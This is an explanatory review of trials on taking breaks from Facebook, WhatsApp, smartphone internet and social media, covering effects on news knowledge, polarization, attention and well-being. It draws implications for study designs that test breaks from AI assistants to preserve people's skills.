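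These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Allcott and colleagues note that, after controlling for other demographic differences, Republicans in their sample scored 0.48 SD higher than Democrats, a gap eight times as large. The Instagram result was also not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests (p = 0.14). In analyses the researchers did not plan in advance, the Facebook effect was larger among people over 35, and the Instagram effect was larger among women under 25. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, the report on a trial during the 2022 French presidential election, puts the average gain across Facebook trials at 0.05 SD.

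Instagram users moved all the time they saved to other apps, so their improvement must have come mainly from the difference between Instagram and those apps. Facebook users spent some of their saved time away from their phones, which could explain part of their gain. The 2018 participants reported spending more time offline, but nobody tracked their phone use.

### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Cyprus

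In Bosnia and Herzegovina, a week without Facebook made people think worse of other ethnic groups. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) asked one group to deactivate Facebook from July 7 to July 14, 2019, and a control group to carry on as usual. The trial was completed by 353 people. That week includes the annual commemoration of the 1995 genocide in Srebrenica, when discussion of the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995 intensifies.

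People who left scored 0.24 SD lower on an index of regard for other ethnic groups, although the researchers had expected them to become friendlier toward other groups once they stopped seeing divisive posts. They reported cooler feelings toward members of those groups, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to cooperate with them.

To find out why, Asimovic and colleagues used census data to divide participants by how ethnically mixed their towns were. Leaving Facebook clearly lowered regard for other groups in the less mixed half but made no difference in the more mixed half. The researchers suggest that people in less mixed towns meet other groups mainly online, if they meet them at all. When these people left Facebook, they lost that contact and spent more time with friends and family, who probably belonged to their own group. During a week of mourning, many of their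 conversations may have been about the war.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it only after the surprising result, and splitting 353 people in half leaves few in each half. Dropout is another concern. After learning which group they were in, about 35% of those assigned to leave Facebook either never confirmed they would take part or replied too late, compared with 25% of the control group. If the people who refused to leave were friendlier to other groups than those who agreed, their absence could account for part of the difference.

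A second trial gave partial support. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) used the same design in Cyprus, an island divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. It found no overall effect on attitudes toward the other group, but among people who took part in 2021, the effect depended on how mixed their offline contacts were, as it had in Bosnia.

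In both trials, leaving Facebook reduced anxiety. Anxiety fell by 0.37 SD in Bosnia, much more than in the United States, perhaps because posts that week were unusually distressing. The table compares the Facebook trials.

| Trial | Break, and what the control group did | News knowledge | Attitudes to the other side | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | 4 weeks; control left for 1 day | 0.19 SD lower | Issue polarization 0.10 SD lower | Well-being 0.09 SD higher |
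| Bosnia, 2019 | 1 week; control kept Facebook | 0.27 SD lower | Regard for other ethnic groups 0.24 SD lower | Anxiety 0.37 SD lower |
| United States, 2020 | 6 weeks; control left for 1 week | 0.10 SD lower | No significant change | Emotional state 0.06 SD better |
| Cyprus | 1 week; control kept Facebook | Possibly lower | No significant change overall | Anxiety lower |

In the three trials that give a figure, longer breaks came with smaller losses of news knowledge. Allcott and colleagues had suggested after the 2018 trial that this might happen, because people need time to find other sources. The 2020 phone data do not support that explanation, since people hardly increased their use of news apps. The trials also used different quizzes, and the headlines before a presidential election were hard to miss. More than one of these differences probably contributed.

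### WhatsApp trials in Brazil, India and South Africa

Most of this evidence comes from feeds, the streams of posts that a platform selects for each user. In much of the world, political news and rumors travel through WhatsApp messages instead. In *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025) tested partial breaks from WhatsApp before the 2024 elections in Brazil, India and South Africa, and 2,220 people completed the trial. Quitting entirely would have cut participants off from family and work, so the researchers paid one group to use WhatsApp for no more than 10 minutes a day (the team's 2025 slides give the limit as five) and another to avoid its photos, videos and other media. Both restrictions lasted four weeks for the treatment groups and three days for a control group.

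The researchers then showed participants eight headlines, four true and four false, and asked whether they had seen each one before and whether it was true. This let the researchers separate exposure to news from the ability to judge it. Participants who had cut down on WhatsApp had seen fewer of both the false and the true stories, but were no better at telling them apart. Their political attitudes did not change either, although they felt better, particularly if they had spent more of their time offline.

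The same thing had happened in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. A break from WhatsApp media reduced recall of false rumors but did not make beliefs more accurate, according to the abstract on the *Deactivation Experiment* page of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). In December 2025, the center announced a much larger trial. Researchers plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks and to measure news knowledge, exposure to hostility, attitudes to other groups and well-being. They had published no results by early December 2026.

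### News and false claims disappear together

A feed mixes reliable reports with rumors, and leaving it cuts off both. In 2020, people who left Facebook knew less about current events and perhaps believed fewer falsehoods. Whether a person is better off depends on what they read before and what replaces it. Leaving may benefit someone who mostly saw rumors more than someone who saw newspaper articles only through Facebook.

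None of these trials shows that a break makes people better at judging what they read. In the WhatsApp trial, people saw fewer false headlines but were no better at recognizing them. The gain in 2020 could also have come from seeing fewer false claims, and the researchers did not test how well participants judged claims that were new to everyone. In the Bosnian trial, participants who left Facebook answered "unsure" to an average of 3.62 of eight news questions, compared with 3.29 in the control group. They were unsure because they lacked information, which is better than being confidently wrong but is not a sign of better reasoning.

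It is also unclear how much damage social media use does that a break could undo. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, analyzed records of Americans' online activity and two large surveys that followed them over time, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study was not an experiment, so something else that changed along with social media use could have hidden an effect. But if social media use does not weaken this ability, a break would not be expected to improve it by undoing that harm.

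The public has a much more negative view of social media than these results suggest. *Americans Are Negative About Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (Fagan, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in a 2026 Pew Research Center survey said social media is harming their democracy. The trials do not refute this view, because an experiment of this kind takes one person off a platform while nearly everyone they know stays on it (Felton, 2026). Critics of social media are usually worried about what happens when a whole society adopts it. If social media has changed how newspapers write and how politicians speak, a person who quits for six weeks still lives with those changes.

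### How a break from an assistant differs

Like a social media feed, an AI assistant is partly a source of information. Someone who usually asks ChatGPT about tax rules will probably learn less about them during a break, but will also avoid its mistakes. Nobody has measured this tradeoff for AI. Zhao and colleagues did not quiz their participants, although they could have used the kind of quiz Allcott and colleagues gave.

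People mostly use feeds for viewing and assistants for work. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants in the AI trial used the assistant mainly for everyday work tasks. Leaving Facebook gave people an extra hour a day, and the main question was how they would spend it, whereas leaving an assistant usually takes up time because people still have to finish the report or the program.

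Unlike a break from AI, a break from Facebook can also help people without any effort on their part. A person who never sees a false claim about ballots cannot believe it, so six weeks off Facebook gives her six weeks of protection. Keeping a skill takes work on the tasks that use it, so the number of days in an AI break is a poor measure of how much it achieves. In six weeks without AI, an analyst who writes one long report a month would write only one or two, while a programmer might fix dozens of bugs. The lengths that researchers chose for the social media trials are therefore little help in deciding how long an AI break should be.

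The 2018 participants valued Facebook less after doing without it, but people who take a break from an AI assistant may find that they need it more than they thought. In the South Korean diary study, participants underestimated how long their tasks would take without ChatGPT. A drop in later use also means something different for the two technologies. Someone who thinks she spends too long scrolling gets most of what she wants by using Facebook 23% less. A lawyer who wants to keep her drafting skills could use AI 23% less and still write nothing unaided, or use it as much as before and draft one contract a week without it.

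The Bosnian result applies better to AI breaks. What people there lost by leaving Facebook depended on what their town offered in its place. A trainee who gives up AI among experienced colleagues may learn from their corrections, while a freelancer working alone may make the same mistake for two weeks without anyone noticing. An average across both kinds of people could be near zero even if the break helped one and held back the other.

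Felton's distinction between one person leaving and everyone leaving matters at least as much for AI. An employee who gives up her assistant alone has to keep pace with colleagues who still have theirs, one of the pressures the Korean participants described. If the whole office stops on the same day, nobody falls behind the others and there may be more people to ask for help, but the office may get less done. The AI trial assigned individuals, so it cannot show the effects of an office-wide break. Researchers would have to randomly assign whole offices to measure them.

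## Blocking the internet on phones: effects on attention

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well participants could concentrate, which the social media trials did not do. They blocked the internet on people's phones for two weeks and gave them a computerized attention test before and after. Scores rose, which is some evidence that a cognitive measure can change during a short digital break.

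### Two weeks with a phone that only calls and texts

The researchers recruited American and Canadian iPhone users through Prolific, the site Zhao and colleagues also used. After they removed duplicate entries, 467 people remained, with an average age of 32. Of these, 42% worked full time and 29% were students. Everyone agreed to install Freedom, an app that blocked all internet access on the phone, over both Wi-Fi and mobile data. Calls and text messages still worked, and participants could still go online on a laptop or tablet.

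In this crossover trial, the researchers randomly assigned 242 people to block the internet for the first two weeks (the early group) and 225 to block it for the next two (the late group). Both groups answered surveys and took the attention test at the start, after two weeks and after four. The late group served as the control for the first two weeks. The researchers could then see whether the late group improved when it blocked the internet and whether the early group kept its gains.

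Most people did not keep to the break. Only 266 of the 467 set up the block, and 119, about a quarter, kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that 70% of the people they assigned to two weeks without AI fully complied. The difference in payment probably explains much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues paid people for staying off AI, whereas Castelo and colleagues paid everyone the same and told them they would get the money even if they gave up. Going without maps, email and every other online service on a phone may also be harder than going without an AI assistant.

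The volunteers were also motivated to cut their phone use, with 83% rating their motivation at five or higher on a seven-point scale. Compliance might be even lower if an employer imposed a similar block on less willing staff. Adrian Ward, one of the researchers, recommends in the McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* that employers who offer such apps let workers decide whether to use them.

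Even so, average phone use fell by about half, from 314 minutes a day to 161, among the 92 people in the early group who sent in screenshots of their phone's usage log all three times.

### What the attention test measures

Sustained attention is the ability to stay focused on a task over time. The researchers measured it with a five-minute online test called the gradual-onset continuous performance task, in which photographs of cities and mountains fade from one to the next. Participants press the space bar for a city and do nothing for a mountain. Nine out of ten pictures are cities, so pressing soon becomes automatic, and someone whose mind has wandered is likely to press for a mountain too.

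The score, called d-prime, combines both kinds of error, missed cities and wrong presses for mountains:

d-prime = z(share of cities pressed) − z(share of mountains pressed)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A person who presses for 98% of the cities and 24% of the mountains scores about 2.75, the early group's average at the start. If she wrongly pressed for 20% of the mountains instead of 24%, her score would rise to about 2.9, roughly the group's average after two weeks without mobile internet.

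The test most closely resembles jobs in which people watch a steady stream for something rare. *Concentration Ability May Get Better With Age*, from the Association for Psychological Science, connects research on sustained attention with repetitive tasks such as truck driving and baggage screening. An analyst writing a report also needs to concentrate, but she has to remember her argument, decide which figures matter and find her place after interruptions, none of which the five-minute test requires. A higher score may mean that she would drift off less often while writing, but it is little evidence that her report would be better.

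### Results for attention, mental health and well-being

The table gives average scores at the start, after two weeks and after four. The mental health score combines answers to questions about depression, anxiety, anger, social anxiety and personality functioning, and a higher score means fewer symptoms. The well-being score combines life satisfaction with positive and negative feelings.

| Measure | Early group (block in weeks 1–2) | Late group (block in weeks 3–4) |
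|---|---|---|
| Attention test (d-prime) | 2.75 → 2.91 → 2.85 | 2.85 → 2.81 → 3.00 |
| Self-rated attention lapses (1–6, lower is better) | 3.50 → 2.68 → 2.79 | 3.55 → 3.33 → 2.75 |
| Mental health (1–7) | 4.58 → 5.22 → 5.08 | 4.45 → 4.49 → 5.11 |
| Well-being (1–7) | 4.65 → 5.05 → 4.89 | 4.45 → 4.54 → 4.93 |
| Phone use (minutes a day) | 314 → 161 → 265 | 336 → 322 → 190 |

Attention scores improved in each group during its own break and at no other time. This result comes from the 244 people who completed valid tests on all three occasions, just over half of those who signed up. Castelo and colleagues reported an effect size of 0.24 for the early group, dividing the gain by the standard deviation (SD) of individual changes rather than the SD of scores among people. A rough conversion to the second measure, using the published standard errors and subtracting the late group's small decline,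 gives a gain of about a quarter of an SD. That would move an average person from the 50th to about the 60th percentile.

Mental health and well-being improved more than attention. Castelo and colleagues note that the effect on depression symptoms was larger than the average effect of antidepressants, but warn that their sample and treatment differ from those in clinical research. The comparison also makes the phone block look better because antidepressant trials compare the drug with a placebo, while people in this trial knew whether they were taking the break and rated their own symptoms.

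According to the abstract, 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but 87.5% would be expected to do so by chance if each score were equally likely to rise or fall and the outcomes were unrelated. On attention alone, 59% of the early group improved over the first two weeks, compared with 46% of the late group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

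### Is it like being ten years younger?

Castelo and colleagues describe the attention gain as about the same size as ten years of age-related decline. The figure comes from a 2015 study of 10,000 people who took the same test. According to Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, that study found that accuracy rises through young adulthood, peaks in the early forties and then slowly falls.

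The comparison therefore does not suit the people in the trial, whose average age was 32. Someone ten years younger than that would usually score slightly lower. The comparison makes sense only for people well past their early forties, and even for them it may mislead, because accuracy changes so gradually with age that a modest gain can equal a decade of decline. Castelo and colleagues also estimate that the gain is about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on the same test. This gives a better idea of the gain's size because it does not depend on age.

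### How people used the time, and what lasted

When asked about ten activities, participants said that during the break they spent more time than usual seeing people in person, exercising, being outdoors, reading and doing hobbies, and less time watching videos and following the news on any device. They also reported sleeping about 17 minutes longer a night. People who left Facebook in 2020 spent most of the time they saved on other apps, but the phone block made nearly all of those apps unavailable.

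These changes statistically accounted for much of the improvement in mood, but none of the improvement in attention. Castelo and colleagues suggest that people without a constant source of distraction get practice focusing on one thing at a time, but they did not test this idea.

Two weeks after the early group got mobile internet back, its well-being had slipped, but its well-being and mental health were both still above their starting levels. The evidence on attention is less clear. The group's average score was 2.85, compared with 2.75 at the start of the break and 2.91 at the end. The drop from 2.91 could be due to chance, but Castelo and colleagues do not report that 2.85 was significantly higher than 2.75.

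Phone use had partly rebounded to 265 minutes a day, still 49 minutes less than at the start, so any lasting benefit might come from continued lower use rather than a restored ability. The crossover design also left no comparison group without a break at this stage, because the late group was taking its own. This would be a serious drawback in a trial of skills, where lasting effects matter most.

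### Other explanations for the gain

The late group's score fell from 2.85 to 2.81 between its first and second attempts at the test, before its break began, so practice with the test is unlikely to explain much of the early group's gain.

Expectations are harder to rule out. Participants knew the study was about how smartphones affect well-being. The late group reported significantly fewer lapses of attention after the first two weeks, although its phone use had barely changed. The attention test is harder to influence than a questionnaire, but scores still depend partly on effort. People who had just spent two weeks trying to improve their concentration may have tried harder during the five dull minutes than people still waiting for their turn. Castelo and colleagues suggest that future trials give the control group another activity that its members also expect to help.

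Low compliance would normally make a trial underestimate the effect of a full break. But the attention gain was hardly larger among people who kept the block on for at least 10 days (0.26) than among all participants (0.23). Looking only at people who complied can bias a result, but Castelo and colleagues take the gains among all participants as a sign that cutting down may be enough. Some of the gain may also have come from taking part in the study.

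The break may also have affected scores only by changing what people did just before the test. Jacquet, Lepers and colleagues (2023), in *Acute smartphone use impairs vigilance and inhibition capacities*, randomly assigned 80 young adults to spend 45 minutes on their phones or watching a documentary. They found that phone use made people less alert and less able to hold back a response, which the mountain pictures require. Someone who could not use her phone at breakfast might therefore score higher that morning without any lasting change in her ability to concentrate. Jacquet and colleagues asked participants to stay off their phones for at least three hours before the session. A similar rule in a break trial would help to distinguish the temporary effect of rest from a lasting improvement in attention.

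A nearby phone might distract people even when they are not using it, but the evidence is mixed. Castelo and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found a small effect. Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022), in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect*, repeated an influential experiment by Ward and colleagues and found that where people kept their phones made no difference to their scores on a memory task or a task that required holding back responses.

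### Smaller studies of phone breaks

In a smaller trial, *Does a 7-day restriction on the use of social media* (van Wezel, Abrahamse and Vanden Abeele, 2021), 76 students set timers on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube for a week in February 2020. One group was supposed to halve its use of these apps and the other to cut it by only 10%. Before and after the week, the students took two attention tests: pressing a key for every digit on a screen except 3, and clicking a mouse in time with a beep. Cutting down had no effect on either test.

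This result does not contradict the larger trial, because the two groups behaved similarly. The control group cut its social media time by 38% and the other group by 57%, while total phone use fell by about 15% and 13%, respectively. The trial was also small. A simple comparison of groups this size is likely to detect only effects of about 0.6 SD or more, which is more than twice the gain that Castelo and colleagues found. Students in both groups rated their attention as better after the week, even though their test scores had not changed.

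Other studies of phone breaks cannot isolate the effect of the break. In the randomized trial *Progressive Smartphone Restriction Combined with Psychoeducational Guidance and Pre-Sleep Autonomic Regulation* (2026), both groups of students restricted their phone use for 14 days, and one also received coaching and relaxation exercises. In *Effects of a five-day evening smartphone restriction* (2026), 28 students gave up their phones and similar devices after 6 p.m. The half who were less anxious about being without a phone slept 45 minutes longer and reacted faster in the morning. There was no control group, so practice on the test could explain the faster reactions. *Problematic Smartphone Use Leads to Behavioral and Cognitive Self-Control Deficits* (Fabio, Stracuzzi and Lo Faro, 2022) used reaction-time, memory and attention tasks to study three days without a phone, but did not randomly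 assign people to give it up.

### General capacities and practiced skills

Sustained attention is a general capacity that people use in almost everything they do. Skills such as writing a contract, fixing a program or diagnosing a patient depend on knowledge and habits specific to each kind of task, which people maintain by doing that task.

A general capacity such as attention may benefit from a break that nobody has planned in detail. A lawyer who loses mobile internet for two weeks will still use her attention when she reads, drives or talks to a friend, with fewer interruptions. Two weeks without AI would not give her the same incidental practice at drafting, so the phone trial can't be used to estimate how long a skill takes to recover. Attention scores changed within two weeks, but a skill that has faded over several years may need much more time, along with correction from somebody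 who still has it.

It is unclear whether a break from AI would improve even attention. Phones interrupt people with notifications, while an assistant usually waits for a question. An assistant might still weaken concentration by letting people avoid the difficult parts of a task. If so, people would stay with a problem for longer without it. Castelo and colleagues did not test this, since their participants could use any online tool on a computer, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure attention.

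People in the AI trial felt more competent two weeks after their break, but the phone trials give a reason to be careful with that result. The late group in the larger phone trial reported fewer attention lapses before its own break began, and students in the smaller one rated their attention more highly after a week of cutting down on social media, but test scores did not improve in either case. People who have given up an AI assistant for two weeks could likewise feel more capable without writing or coding any better.

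## Quitting, cutting down and setting limits: which breaks last

Most of the breaks described so far required people to stop using a service completely for a set period. Other trials have asked people to use it an hour less a day, paid them for each hour they cut, or given them software that enforces limits they choose. These less strict designs matter for AI because few people with deadlines can do without an assistant for two weeks. The evidence comes almost entirely from studies of social media and smartphones, and it concerns mood and time spent, not skill.

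### Why the pooled studies disagree

Many trials of social media breaks are small, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the more precise trials. These averages disagree. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) pooled ten studies with 4,674 participants and found no significant change in positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. Longer breaks did no better than shorter ones. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 randomized trials with 5,544 participants and found that well-being improved by 0.17 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. A June 2026 preprint, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, combined 35 studies with 7,160 participants and found improvements ranging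 from 0.14 SD for fear of missing out to 0.36 SD for general well-being.

The analyses disagree partly because they counted different things as a break. The one that found no effect included only trials of complete abstinence, while the other two also included trials in which people cut down. Cutting down may work better. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) compared the two approaches. Depression symptoms fell by 0.33 SD in the seven trials that limited use. In the three that required abstinence, the effect was about half as large and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two approaches could easily be chance (p = 0.36), and Burnell and colleagues found no consistent difference in their larger set.

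The teams also measured different outcomes, and the analysis that found no effect did not cover depression, the outcome that improves most often. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being* (Plackett, 2023) reviewed 23 studies. Depression improved in seven of the ten that measured it, but only nine of the 23 found a clear improvement in mental well-being overall.

Study size may matter too, because small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, which raises the average effect among published ones. The ten studies that showed no effect averaged about 470 participants, compared with about 170 in Burnell and colleagues' set. The 2020 Facebook trial, far larger than either average, improved mood by only 0.06 SD, though its comparison group also took a week off instead of using Facebook as usual. In the depression analysis, adjusting for missing studies lowered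 the estimate only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.25 SD.

Plackett rated 22 of the 23 studies as weak, mostly because they recruited whichever university students were available. In the depression analysis, only four of the ten trials included the results of people who broke the rules, so the other six may be biased.

### How long a break should be

*Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed an earlier meta-analysis that had found almost no overall effect. The reanalysis removed seven studies that had not tested a break or a reduction, and sorted the rest by length. Breaks shorter than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 SD, while those of a week or more improved it by 0.156 SD. Averaging the two had hidden both effects. Thrul and colleagues recommend at least one week and suggest that about three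 weeks may be best.

The three-week figure is shaky because the studies were not randomly assigned a length. A one-day study may also have differed from a three-week one in whom it recruited, how much it paid participants and which apps it covered. None of the trials in the depression analysis lasted more than three weeks, so there is also little evidence about whether benefits fall after that point.

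A better test is to vary the length of the break within one experiment. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes a trial that randomly assigned people to give up social media for one to four weeks or to carry on as usual. Even four weeks made no difference to daily well-being or loneliness. It also describes a study in which participants kept their use to 10 minutes a day for nine weeks, with no effect on well-being or academic success. That study is one of the few in this literature to measure performance.

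These averages describe how people feel, mostly at the end of the break. Only three of the ten depression trials measured symptoms again later. Finding out which breaks last requires looking at individual trials that followed people after they were free to return to their old habits.

### A week without a phone or an hour less a day

The most direct comparison is a German experiment by Brailovskaia, Delveaux and colleagues, *Finding the "sweet spot" of smartphone use* (2022), which randomly divided 619 smartphone users into three groups. For a week, 200 people put their phones away completely, 226 used them for an hour less each day, and 193 carried on as usual. The researchers surveyed everyone before the week, just after it, and one and four months later.

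The people who cut down gave up about seven hours of phone use in total. If the abstainers were typical users, who spend more than three hours a day on their phones, they gave up more than 21 hours. Yet four months later the two groups reported similar reductions in daily use, 38 minutes for the abstainers and 45 minutes for those who had cut down, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Fewer smartphones, more well-being* (2022).

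Those figures overstate the effect, because the control group also reported using its phones 15 minutes less. Subtracting this leaves a drop since the start of about 22 minutes for abstainers and 30 for the people who cut down. The order reverses when the groups' use at four months is compared directly. Abstainers then used their phones 25 minutes less than the control group, a significant difference, and the people who cut down used them 16 minutes less, which could be chance. The results differ because the group that cut down happened to start out using its phones 13 minutes a day more than the control group. Neither quitting nor cutting down clearly reduced later use more than the other.

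Brailovskaia and colleagues conclude that complete abstinence is unnecessary and that the benefits of cutting down were more stable. After four months, only the people who had cut down were significantly better off than the control group in life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, each by about a quarter of an SD. But the abstainers' scores on these measures had moved in the same direction and did not differ significantly from those of the people who had cut down. There is good evidence that a small cut did about as well as a complete break, but weaker evidence that it did better.

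*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* criticizes the study for relying on participants' estimates of their own phone use, because such estimates are notoriously unreliable.

A longer trial by the same research center had a stronger result. In *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone*, Precht, Mertens and colleagues (2023) asked one group to use their phones an hour less each day for two weeks. Of those who completed the study, 85% managed this on at least nine of the 14 days, according to their diaries. Compliance was much lower in the trial that blocked phone internet, which measured compliance with software instead of diaries. Three months later, the people who had cut down reported 177 minutes of phone use a day, compared with 239 at the start and 220 in the control group.

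Precht and colleagues asked another group to make the same cut and also exercise for an extra half hour a day. Three months later, this group used their phones only 10 minutes a day less than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Two changes at once may be harder to keep up than one, which could also be a problem for employers who combine an AI break with other new routines.

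A modest cut may last because people can keep it up. Someone who spends a week using her phone an hour less can follow the same rule afterwards, while someone who gives it up for the week has no rule to follow when she gets it back. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Cutting use by an hour has no obvious equivalent for AI assistants. Some people in the main AI trial used ChatGPT for as little as 15 minutes a day, and an assistant can write a report in a minute. If the aim is to practice, it would make more sense to cut by task, such as by drafting one report in four without help.

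### Paying people to cut down

In *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), two of the economists behind the Facebook trials and a colleague recorded phone use directly. They asked about 2,000 Americans to install an Android app that checked every five seconds which program was on the screen. The experiment ran from March to July 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day. As in the 2018 Facebook trial, the recruitment ads did not reveal the study's purpose.

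For three weeks, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. This group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. They still used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the bonus ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

The effect therefore lasted but was fading. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would fall below five minutes a day within about three months of the last payment. The total time saved over those later weeks would nearly equal the time saved while people were being paid. That is a good return on three weeks of small payments, but the habit would eventually come back.

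The bonus also made people feel slightly better, raising well-being by 0.09 SD. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, attributes the gain mainly to people reporting that they could concentrate better and were less easily distracted. The researchers did not test participants' concentration.

Many participants evidently valued an hour on social media at less than $2.50, so the same bonus would probably do less to reduce AI use at work.

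### Limits that people set for themselves

The same experiment also tested a milder tool, a feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. The researchers gave it to a random 60% of participants, independently of the bonus. When the time ran out, the app closed. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, but most users could postpone a limit for a while, in many cases after a wait of up to 20 minutes.

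Without being paid to, 89% of participants set limits tight enough to affect their usual use, and 78% still had such limits in the last weeks of the study. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks and was still 19 minutes lower in the final week. If people had kept strictly to the limits they chose, use would have fallen by about 53 minutes a day, and it fell less mostly because they postponed their limits.

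About half of the time saved by the limits went to other apps, which people were less likely to have limited. The bonus did not detectably increase use of other apps. Someone who limits ChatGPT but not a second assistant may likewise switch to the second.

Limits help people use a service less while the limits are switched on. The researchers never removed them to see whether use stayed lower, so the steady 16% reduction is not evidence of a lasting effect in the sense used here. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, a separate trial of an app with self-set limits, found that users spent less time on the apps that troubled them most, but their self-efficacy, or confidence in their own abilities, did not significantly improve, possibly because the software limited their use for them.

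### Why cutting down now makes it easier later

Allcott and colleagues explain these results with a model that has two parts, habit and self-control. Habit means that using something now increases the desire to use it later. The model treats it as a stock that builds up with use and wears off over time:

next period's habit = ρ × (this period's habit + this period's use)

The number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, determines how much carries over from one period to the next. Suppose it is 0.5, and a person uses social media 60 minutes less a day for one three-week period. Her habit will be weaker by the equivalent of 30 minutes in the next period and 15 minutes in the one after, even if she returns at once to her old level of use. A weaker habit makes the apps less appealing, so she probably won't return at once, and the effect will fade more slowly. A temporary cut should therefore lower later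 use for a while, as the bonus did, before the effect wears off.

The self-control part is that people use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. People who expect this will want a limit to hold them to their earlier plan, while those who don't will see no need for one. Most participants fell somewhere in between. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. But people in the control group repeatedly underestimated their future app use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

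This misjudgment helps explain why people who want limits seldom set them, but it is probably not the only reason. Six minutes is only about 4% of daily use. Before the experiment, only 23% of participants were moderately or very interested in limits, and about 5% of the people who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use. Yet more than three-quarters kept limits once the researchers had given them a tool and helped them choose settings. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. The limits built into phones are also easy to override.

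Participants knew their use was habit-forming but did little about it. They predicted almost exactly how much the bonus would reduce their use, and they expected the reduction to continue after it ended. They also knew about the bonus three weeks before it began and could have made the paid weeks easier by cutting down early. But they reduced their use by only five minutes a day in that time, about 12% of what the model predicts for people who take the habit fully into account. An employee may similarly keep using an assistant despite understanding that relying on it today will make it harder to do without next month.

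Habit and self-control problems reinforce each other in the model. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use the six apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems. Without habit, the reduction would be about 22 minutes. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%, according to the 2026 brief. A single rule for a whole office would therefore restrict some people heavily and hardly affect others.

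The model has a gap when applied to AI. The 2026 brief notes that habit is not always harmful, because people may use something more as they learn to get more out of it. A programmer may use an assistant more each month because she has gotten better at instructing it, because she opens it without thinking, or because she can no longer do the work without it. Only the last is deskilling, but all three would look the same in a record of her use.

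### A pause before the app opens

Some tools set no limit on use but interrupt people when they open an app. One sec, an app developed by Frederik Riedel, shows a message, imposes a short wait and then lets the user continue or turn back. In a six-week study of 280 users, which Riedel coauthored, people turned back on 36% of their attempts to open the apps they had chosen to restrict. TIME reported that openings fell by 57% in total, partly because people also tried to open the apps less often. Together, the two figures imply that attempts fell by about a third.

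The fall in attempts is more interesting than the share of people who turned back, because it suggests that the pause weakened the habit of reaching for the app. But it is weak evidence that the habit would stay broken. The pause was there throughout, so people may have made fewer attempts because they expected it. Anyone who installs an app that adds a pause also wants to cut down.

Gentler reminders may wear off quickly. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* used built-in iPhone features that were easy to turn off, and participants' old patterns of use began to return after a few days.

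A pause seems well suited to AI assistants because it comes when a person is deciding whether to try a problem herself. A writing tool could, for example, prompt the user for a rough first sentence before offering a draft. But a pause alone gives no practice, since a person can wait ten seconds and then ask the assistant anyway.

### Rebound

After some breaks, use soon returns almost to its old level. *The influence of smartphone reduction on heart rate variability* (Dale, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers asked 111 university students to use their phones for less than two hours a day. After three weeks, they felt better than the control group, but their screen time then rose rapidly and was nearing its starting level by the follow-up.

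In other studies, including those of the phone internet block and the 2020 Facebook break, use rebounded only partly. An earlier review cited in *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* also found less screen time during and after breaks from phones.

None of these trials recorded higher average use after a break than before it. The one-week study of social media restriction also measured people's desire to use the services, both by asking them and by testing for desires they might not report, and found no increase on either measure. A break from AI probably won't lead to a binge either, although, unlike a break from social media, it can leave a backlog of work that could cause one.

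Complete breaks also have a drawback that figures on later use don't measure. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* points out that people who leave social media can lose information, support and contact with groups that organize there. Breaks at a fixed time of day may have fewer drawbacks. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports a trial in which families found an overnight curfew the easiest rule to keep, and it improved teenagers' reported sleep most consistently. An office might keep its first hour free of AI for the same reason.

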